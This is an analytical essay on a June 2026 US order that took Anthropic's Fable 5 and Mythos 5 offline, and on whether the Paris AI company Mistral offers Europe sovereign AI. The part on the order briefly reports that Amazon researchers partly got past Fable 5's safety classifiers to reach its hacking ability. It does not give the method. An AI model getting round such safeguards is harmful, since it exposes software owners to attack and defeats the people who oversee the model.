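# Mistral as Europe's answer to US restrictions on AI access: Fortune's August 2026 argument examined

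## Fortune's argument and the company it is about

On 5 August 2026 the American business magazine *Fortune* published a profile of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) asked whether Mistral could keep Europe from depending on American AI that Washington can withhold. The profile responded to a US government order in June that took offline the two strongest models of Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company. It ran in *Fortune's* August/September issue on Europe, with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on the cover.

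Nolan begins in May, when Mensch told a thinly attended hearing of the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state", permanently dependent on American technology. The order came a month later. Mensch called it "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about", which is what one would expect from someone who sells the remedy. The article is a profile and never sets its argument out in steps. Put in order, the steps are these:

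1. Washington can cut Europe off from an AI model that Europe needs.
2. That danger makes control over one's own AI worth more.
3. Mistral is the most viable European supplier of such control.
4. Mistral's models trail the leading American ones and some Chinese ones.
5. Mistral relies on American chips and American cloud partners as it tries to catch up.

Washington showed in June that it can cut off access to a model, but whether Europe needs that model is a judgement. Nolan bases the case for need on cybersecurity. In tests, Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws and exploited them unaided, carrying out entire attacks. European firms and governments wanted it so that they could patch their own systems before attackers had anything as good. They needed the very best model for one kind of work. A company that uses AI to sort invoices has no such need and could probably change suppliers with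 little loss. The claim is therefore strongest for the customers whom a weaker model would serve worst, which is a problem for an argument that presents Mistral as the answer.

The claim that the cut-off shows the value of control is also a judgement. According to Fortune's summary line for Nolan's article, Mistral's push for sovereign AI "looks more appealing than ever". (Sovereign AI is AI whose models, data and computing a country or company controls, though people differ widely on how much control the term implies.) Nolan quotes European politicians who were alarmed by the order, and reports that companies have moved faster towards "model-agnostic" systems, which let them swap one model for another. This shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can protect itself against losing one supplier by adding a second American one, without owning any more of its AI. But both suppliers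 would answer to the US government, so a customer who fears its intervention more than an ordinary outage has a reason to look elsewhere.

Nolan writes only that, after the order, Mistral "looked like Europe's most viable alternative". This is easy to accept because Mistral has few European competitors. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that well-financed startups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) lists the other contenders as of September 2026. Germany's Aleph Alpha concentrates on governments and regulated industries and does not compete at the frontier, Helsing works in defence, and the Swiss project Apertus offers fully open models together with their training data. None of them is a close substitute for a general-purpose American model. But the most viable European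 alternative may still not be good enough, and the comparison leaves out every option that is not a European company.

Anyone can check the two remaining claims, about model quality and American suppliers, against test results and contracts, and Mistral's managers do not seriously dispute either. Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, told Nolan that all of the company's new computing capacity runs on hardware from Nvidia, the American chipmaker. How much this matters is a question of judgement. Nolan calls Mistral "somewhat dependent" on American technology, which is mild if a government that can withhold models can also withhold the chips needed to run them.

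Fortune leaves the question in its title unanswered. Nolan writes near the end that it is "still an open question" whether Mensch will embrace the role of European champion or catch the American leaders. In *Europe’s tech sovereignty is facing its biggest test yet*, the editor's letter for the same issue, Sam Forsdick (2026) writes only of "hopes" that Mistral could be the answer. Mensch also may not want that role. He presents Mistral as a global company, and around 40% of its revenue comes from clients outside Europe.

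### Models, weights and who can switch them off

The argument depends on where a model runs and who holds its files. A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using enormous quantities of text. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training and inference usually take place on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use. "Compute" means the total computing capacity available, measured either in GPUs or in the megawatts of electrical power that a data centre can supply to them.

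A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Companies use the term loosely in their announcements. In October 2026, a Fortune headline reported Mistral's statement that its new model, Large 4, reached "frontier" performance among open models for coding and cyber defence, which is a much narrower standard.

Most customers of the leading American companies have hosted access, meaning the model runs on the supplier's computers and the customer sends and receives text over the internet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference? (2026)* defines a closed model the same way, as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. Because the customer never has a copy of the model, the supplier can cut off access at any time, by choice or because a government demands it.

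The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters. Definitions differ in strictness. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* requires that anyone be able to download the parameters and modify them freely, while *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also requires a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. Some licences forbid commercial use or charge for it. Here "open-weight" means any model that people can download and run on their own machines, whatever its licence terms. Self-hosting means running a model on computers that one owns or controls.

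Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, shows the practical difference between using a model on the company's servers and downloading it. It has 7.3 billion parameters. In a common format each parameter takes up two bytes, so the file is a little under 15 gigabytes. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* documentation puts the GPU memory needed at about 16 gigabytes, or about 4 if the parameters are compressed, which a single graphics card can hold. The same documentation gives 30 March 2025 as the model's retirement date and names a newer model as its replacement. Customers who relied on Mistral's servers had to move, while those who had downloaded the file could keep using it. The weights remain available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

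Self-hosting therefore protects against a switch-off, but only for customers who do it. A customer who uses an open-weight model through Mistral's servers relies on hosted access like any other hosted customer, but can move the model elsewhere. The largest models need many GPUs, which a self-hosting customer must buy or rent.

### Mistral from 2023 to 2026

Mensch, Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded Mistral in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had met as students, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023), an announcement by Lightspeed, the American venture capital firm that led the first investment. All three came from American-owned laboratories. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind on language-model projects that included Chinchilla and Flamingo, and Lample and Lacroix had led the development of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Few people had trained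 models at that scale, and one investor told Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, that this scarcity was a key reason for backing the team.

The founders' pitch to investors dates from the same spring, and a copy later appeared online as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024). It already contains much of the sovereignty argument. The founders wrote that all the major developers were American and that Europe had no serious contender, which they called "a major geopolitical issue". They promised models that customers could run on private clouds or their own devices, and aimed to offer the best technology in the field by 2027. The memo lists Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, as part of the founding team. He has since given up a formal advisory role.

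The memo complained that businesses using closed models had to send sensitive data to a black box, possibly under foreign jurisdiction, could not connect the model's inner workings to their own software, and did not know what data had gone into it. It did not list the danger that a government might have the model switched off. The June 2026 order gave Mistral that additional argument for a product it already offered.

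In their memo, the founders reserved the "strongest and most specialised models" for negotiated access, and Mistral has sold proprietary models alongside the open ones ever since. In public, Mistral emphasised openness. Its mission statement of 27 September 2023, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, presented open-weight models as an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" and argued that companies running models on their own infrastructure keep their data private and depend less on a supplier's choices.

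Mistral 7B came out that same day, after about three months of work. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice its size, in every area tested except factual knowledge, where the two were level. Mistral reran the tests for both models itself, so the comparison is consistent but not independent. The company had American and European help from the start. In the announcement, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with the computing cluster, and the operators of Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, for resources.

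Money followed quickly. The law firm Orrick (2026), which has advised Mistral since its founding, lists five equity rounds, that is, sales of new shares to investors:

| Date | Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Seed | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | Series A | €385 million | over €2 billion | |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600 million | about €6 billion | |
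| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung Electronics |

The valuations come from other sources. The Decoder reported the €240 million valuation, when the company was four weeks old, and Nolan reported the €2 billion one. The 2024 figure is inferred from École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025), which describes the following year's €11.7 billion valuation as almost double the previous one. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led the 2025 round, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

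Two of Fortune's figures need a gloss. Nolan writes that Mistral had raised roughly $4 billion by August 2026, citing the data firm PitchBook. The four equity rounds up to then add up to €2.79 billion, or about $3.2 billion. The difference is probably debt. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, describes a loan of $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia GPUs at Mistral's data centre near Paris, and with that loan the total comes to just over $4 billion. (In the 2023 memo the founders had planned to rent 1,536.)

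Nolan also writes that Mistral "is now worth roughly $23 billion", but no investor had yet paid that price. The last completed round valued the company at €11.7 billion, or less than $14 billion. Fortune's number appears to be the price then under discussion. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of negotiations at about €20 billion, or $23 billion. The Series D round closed on 8 September at slightly more, and was still Mistral's latest in early December 2026. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, a Reuters report by Landauro and Howcroft, quotes the chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, as saying that no discussions about a stock market listing were under way. Even at the higher price, Mistral is small compared with its American rivals, and its valuation is about one-fortieth of Anthropic's.

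Europeans founded Mistral and run it, but Americans and South Korea's Samsung own part of it. ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company in 2025 and was its largest shareholder as of June 2026, according to Dina. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the participants in Series D, who include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the state of Luxembourg, an EU-backed fund, and the American investors Nvidia, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and funds that BlackRock manages.

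The Bloomberg report appeared on 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic, and described talks already in progress. Investors were therefore considering nearly twice the old price before they could have reacted to the order. The order may have helped the deal close, or added the last billion, but it cannot explain most of the rise.

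## The US order of June 2026 that took Anthropic's top models offline

The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, which Anthropic released on Tuesday 9 June. Their predecessor was Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to repair their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing members could use it, for defensive work.

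The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation as it happens and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company left a margin for error by setting them to block many harmless requests as well. An older model, Opus, answered those requests instead. At the launch, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions never needed Opus. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use Fable 5 within their ordinary plans only until 22 June, after which they would have to pay by usage until Anthropic had enough capacity.

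Few European public bodies had a Mythos model. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the British AI Security Institute had tested the early version, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* lists NATO among the roughly 200 organisations that eventually joined Glasswing. The EU had only been offered access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme. But the two sides still had to agree on how to make access secure and how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

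### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the order, signed by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (11:21 pm in Paris). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

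CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere.

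Americans therefore lost access because of how Anthropic had to comply, and a later order might not affect them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and whether those users could reach the models indirectly through other software. If AI companies build the same checks, Washington could cut off Europeans without affecting American customers, and far fewer people in the United States would have a reason to complain. This possibility makes Fortune's case for control stronger than the June events alone do.

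### How using a model can count as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Exporters normally check a public list to see whether a product needs a licence, but BIS can also write privately to tell one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs one. The June order was one of these letters, which lawyers call "is informed" letters. Anthropic could have applied for licences, so the order was not formally a ban. But Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, describes the licences required as individually validated, and no company could obtain those for a product that anyone can sign up to use.

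Under section 734.13 of the regulations, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person, even inside the United States, is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an American firm that shows controlled designs to a German employee in Texas has exported them to Germany under this rule.

It is much less clear whether a chat with an AI model is also a release. The user gets a reply but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was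 also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the first model's ability without revealing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat one.

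The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, though Commerce applied the rule to Belgians and Canadians as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives officials a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

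Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the requirement. The legal doubts were serious, but they did not keep the models running, because Anthropic complied with the order the same evening and argued afterwards. A European company that relies on an American supplier would have to expect its supplier to do the same.

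### Whether the evidence justified the order

The Commerce Department feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking ability, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had partly done so. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

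Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later ran the same tests on less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that they found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, any dangerous capability the order denied to foreigners was already available to them elsewhere, even from a Chinese company.

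Asked who had done the government's analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, but the company was announcing a settlement with the department at the time and would have been unwise to invent the researchers' agreement. Their assessment is difficult to reconcile with an emergency that left no time for a warning.

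Still, Anthropic's tests address only the Amazon report. Anthropic had written that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A cautious official could reasonably have treated a small breach as a sign of a larger one to come. Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend, because it stopped a Danish hospital from using the model to check its own software and would not stop an American criminal.

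Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a procedure set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and said that such letters did not require their review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

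Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but it does mean that European customers were exposed to a dispute they had no part in.

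### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". According to Tech Policy Press, it covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove puts the number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Access now depended on the employer's nationality rather than the user's, so a Spanish citizen working for an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but Spain's grid operator could not. Fable 5 remained offline for everyone.

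Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Lutnick's terms, Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly, set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

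Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so European customers got back a slightly more restricted product than the one they had lost.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required such approval. The Tunisian site Noqta reports that his official letter reserved the right to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. If that report is right, access for foreigners has been conditional since then.

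### What Europeans lost

In August, Nolan described the episode as "Washington's two-week shutdown of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model". The order covered two models, and although Commerce ordered an embargo on foreigners, Americans lost access too. Four days after the order, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, had more accurately written of "global access" to Anthropic's "most powerful AI models".

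The stated length is also wrong for most users. The controls lasted 18 days, and other reports give two and a half or roughly three weeks.

| Users | Model | Lost access | Got access (back) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 users in all countries | Fable 5 | 12 June | from 1 July |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June | from 26 June |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | had none to lose | September |

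The two-week figure is correct only for the approved American organisations. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about giving Mythos 5 to its international partners, and ENISA waited until September. Nolan's phrase therefore understates the delay for the cyber-defence work she uses to show Europe's need.

The order does not explain all of that delay, since ENISA and Anthropic had been negotiating terms before it. OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also made its own choices. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Outlook Business reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic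 told ENISA that its invitation no longer stood. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* describes the same split between US security firms and a European agency.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few European companies can have rebuilt their work around it. Those that had tried it could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is how many could use it, and few of them can have come to need it. The companies most likely to have been harmed were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk that Greenberg Traurig singled out.

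The June order is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut Europeans off within hours, but poor evidence of how much that would hurt. Losing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would hurt more, and Commerce's reasoning is not limited to new releases. *Dependence Day?*, a note by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, suggests that advanced AI could turn from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few actors. The council concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet, which fits the small damage in June.

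### OpenAI and the months since

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, and at the government's request offered it first to "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. This differed from the Anthropic order in two ways that mattered to Europeans. Nobody lost a tool they already had, because the models were new, and the limit applied to Americans outside the group as well as to foreigners.

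OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. The framework in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, which lets developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release, is also voluntary. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's top models offline. Kessler connected the two events in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...". The government may therefore be able to delay a release without sending another letter.

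It is hard to tell whether Commerce has sent one, because these letters are private. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text. The main public restriction since then concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also adds licence requirements for chip exports to five more countries, none of them European.

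One part of the rule formally abolishes an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration had never enforced that category. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish technical thresholds so that developers would know in advance which models would cause concern. The changes Morrison Foerster lists do not include such thresholds. Without a public standard, a company in Europe cannot tell in advance which American model might be restricted next.

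Anthropic's own vetting now also limits access to its strongest cybersecurity models. In September neither ENISA nor, according to an insider, the British institute had the newer Mythos 5.1. Security teams can apply for its successor through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Anthropic decides which teams to accept.

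## Whether the order brought Mistral political support and customers

Fortune's claim that the order made Mistral more appealing could mean that more people talked about the company, that politicians backed it, or that customers signed contracts with it. Discussion of Mistral increased within days. Only contracts bring in money for GPUs, and a large company may take months to choose an AI supplier.

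### Le Chaton Fat

In mid-June, social media filled with jokes about a Mistral model that did not exist. Le Chaton Fat, or "fat kitten", began on Mistral's Reddit forum, where users hated the company's decision to rename its chatbot from Le Chat to Vibe, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. They posted invented test results in which it easily beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a mock EU notice that barred it as "too heavy to regulate". Wharton professor Ethan Mollick joked that corporate clients would soon be asking him about it. Mensch joined in, correcting the French to "le gros chaton".

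Nolan takes the memes as a sign that the public hoped for a real alternative to the American laboratories, and Mensch told her that they show what people expect of his company. They are probably partly right, since the joke spread in the same days as the news about Anthropic. But it started as a complaint about a name, among people who already used Mistral's products. The fake charts are funny only to readers who know that Mistral's real models do not beat Fable 5. Sharing one could express hope or mockery, and neither is evidence that Mistral gained customers.

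Mistral used the attention well. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* that Mensch published a series of posts outlining the company's strategy and promising a new open-weight model for the summer, with early access in July. He also conceded there that "we do not yet own the best language models". That week Mistral also named a new marketing chief, Brian Hall, who had run cloud marketing at Amazon and Google. Hall publicly thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position. Few companies recruit an executive at that level in five days, so the order probably did not lead to his hiring.

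### What Mensch told the National Assembly in May

French politicians had heard the case for Mistral a month before the order. Mensch testified under oath on 12 May to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the official record, lists five deputies as present. Mensch had made at least two points, and the order is relevant to only one of them, though Nolan writes that it "proved Mensch's point for him".

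Mensch's two-year deadline was mainly about electricity. France produces about 9 gigawatts more than it needs on average, which data centres could use to produce AI services for sale. Mensch argued that American companies have enough money to buy up this surplus before demand for AI has fully arrived, and that they will do so within two years. After that, he said, anyone who wants to run a large data centre in France will have to wait for new power stations, so Europe had to invest hundreds of billions immediately. He also argued that if European employers come to spend the equivalent of a tenth of their wage bill on AI, and import all of it, about a trillion a year will leave the continent and pay for research elsewhere. At the very end, he said France would become a "vassal state" if it failed to combine its AI skills with its spare power. His arguments may be right, but an American official's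 decision to have a model switched off does not show that they are.

Mensch also argued that anyone who builds AI into essential services, above all in defence, must make sure that nobody can cut off access. He told the deputies that the danger was not theoretical. He had been making the same argument since at least June 2025, when he warned an audience at London Tech Week against letting another country control the on-off switch. Events soon proved him right, so his description of the order as a "validation" is fair on this point.

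His interpretation of the crisis is also useful to him, because he wanted the same governments to buy more from Mistral. A month earlier, he had asked the deputies for public orders, which he preferred to subsidies. By his figures, public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP, and he wanted governments to concentrate it on areas where Europe is strong, by which he meant AI. He pointed out that Luxembourg's central administration had adopted Mistral's products more widely than France's had.

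Mensch's testimony about Mythos fits badly with Fortune's account. He accused an American competitor of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. Flaws are much easier to find once someone has announced where they are, so finding the same ones would prove less than it seems to. But if Mensch was right, the June order deprived European defenders of very little that Mistral could not have provided, and Nolan's main example of Europe's need is weak. If he was wrong, buyers have reason to be cautious about his other claims about what Mistral can replace.

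### What politicians said after the order

Jordan Bardella, a member of the European Parliament and president of the French nationalist party National Rally, called AI "a major issue of national sovereignty" and urged France to fast-track support for Mistral. Nolan also reports that a European politician compared the loss of Mythos to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. The comparison holds in that a single government controlled something others wanted, but importers had relied on Gulf oil for decades, while hardly any European organisation had used Mythos.

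France elects a president in 2027, and Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reports that candidates from across the political spectrum called for more independence from American AI. A French candidate risks little by praising a French company while criticizing Washington. Still, such broad agreement makes state support for Mistral more likely to survive a change of government.

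Support for AI independence does not always mean support for Mistral. In a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Erwan Balanant argued that President Trump's decision obliged France to think about AI that respects its democratic framework. But he mostly complained about AI companies that copy people's work without consent. A French publisher, Nouveau Monde Éditions, has accused Mistral of training its models on pirated copies of its books, which Mistral denies. Mensch has proposed a levy on AI companies' revenue to compensate creative industries, which critics call a cheap way to avoid copyright liability.

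On 17 June Mensch attended the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains and joined a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nolan writes that he sat next to Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. The seat was impressive for the head of a company then worth roughly one-seventieth as much as Anthropic. But European leaders did not intend to confront Trump over the order, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web, and Brussels was hoping for a "circle of trust" with Washington. The European Commission did say that the episode illustrated Europe's need for more technological sovereignty, but that statement did not commit it to any particular supplier.

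### The French plan of 16 June

The most likely political result of the order is the plan that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced four days later. He promised an additional €655 million of public investment in AI and said that France should not depend on partners "capable of turning off the access tap". The government also began giving one million of the state's 2.6 million civil servants a chatbot called the Assistant, which runs on Mistral's models.

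The Assistant predated the reference to the tap. Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), an agreement of 13 November 2025 with the state's digital directorate, DINUM, set out a trial of Mistral's proprietary models to run until June 2026. One stated purpose of the trial was to guide purchasing decisions from the middle of 2026. It began in December and covered 10,000 licences, according to Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an official evaluation. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), a page dated 24 April, already gave the ultimate goal as all 5.7 million public servants in France, including those outside central government.

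A decision about the Assistant was therefore due in June 2026 whatever Washington did. The order may have made it easier for ministers to approve it, or led them to start with a million users rather than fewer, but nobody outside the government can know whether it did. The trial had also given officials a reason to continue that was unrelated to the order. L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique* reports the state's finding that the tool saved up to 16% of the time staff spent summarising documents.

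Modern Ghana reports that installing the Assistant is expected to cost about €700,000, or 70 cents per civil servant. Running it will presumably cost more, but even if Mistral received the whole €700,000, that would be less than a thousandth of the billion in revenue it wanted for 2026. The €655 million is much larger, but Lecornu described it as support for infrastructure, computing power, research, businesses and industry, and the reports mention no share reserved for Mistral.

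A restriction on Mistral's competitors may be worth more to the company than the installation fee. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reports that the state forbids its staff to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and requires them to use a French model instead. This keeps Mistral's best-known rival away from a very large employer. The reasons given were to protect sensitive data and to stop "clandestine" use of consumer chatbots at work, and both would have applied without the June order.

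Lecornu also announced that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, would stop using software from the American company Palantir. The Next Web lists this among the signs that Europe was listening to Mistral's argument. But the government told the deputy Xavier Albertini (2026) that another French company, ChapsVision, would replace Palantir. The French government can buy French software from firms other than Mistral, and it is less likely to choose Mistral as the task becomes more specialised.

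The cross-party committee that had heard Mensch completed its work on 8 July with the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2026). The report describes a "vassalised" France and makes 18 recommendations and 29 proposals, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. The word "vassalised" is close to Mensch's own vocabulary. But the committee had interviewed 112 people over six months, most of that time before the order, and its subject was France's dependence on American technology in general. Like the Assistant, the report belongs to a movement in French politics that was well under way by June. The order gave Lecornu and others an example that voters would understand.

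### Customers and revenue

The published figures on Mistral's business come mostly from its own managers:

| Measure | Figure | Date of the statement or period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annualised revenue run rate | over $400 million | 2025 | Nolan |
| Revenue expected by the end of 2026 | over $1 billion | early 2026 | Nolan |
| Revenue target for the end of 2026 | 1 billion, presumably euros | 12 May 2026 | Assemblée nationale |
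| Large enterprise customers | more than 100 | August 2026 | Nolan |
| Global enterprises supported | 125 or more | September 2026 | Mistral AI |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the first figure does not mean that Mistral earned $400 million in 2025. It is unclear whether the billion refers to revenue earned during 2026 or to the run rate the company hopes to reach in December. Either way, Mistral expected to grow very quickly even before the order. Mensch repeated the target to the deputies a month before Anthropic received the letter. If Mistral reaches the target, it will have met a plan that did not depend on the order.

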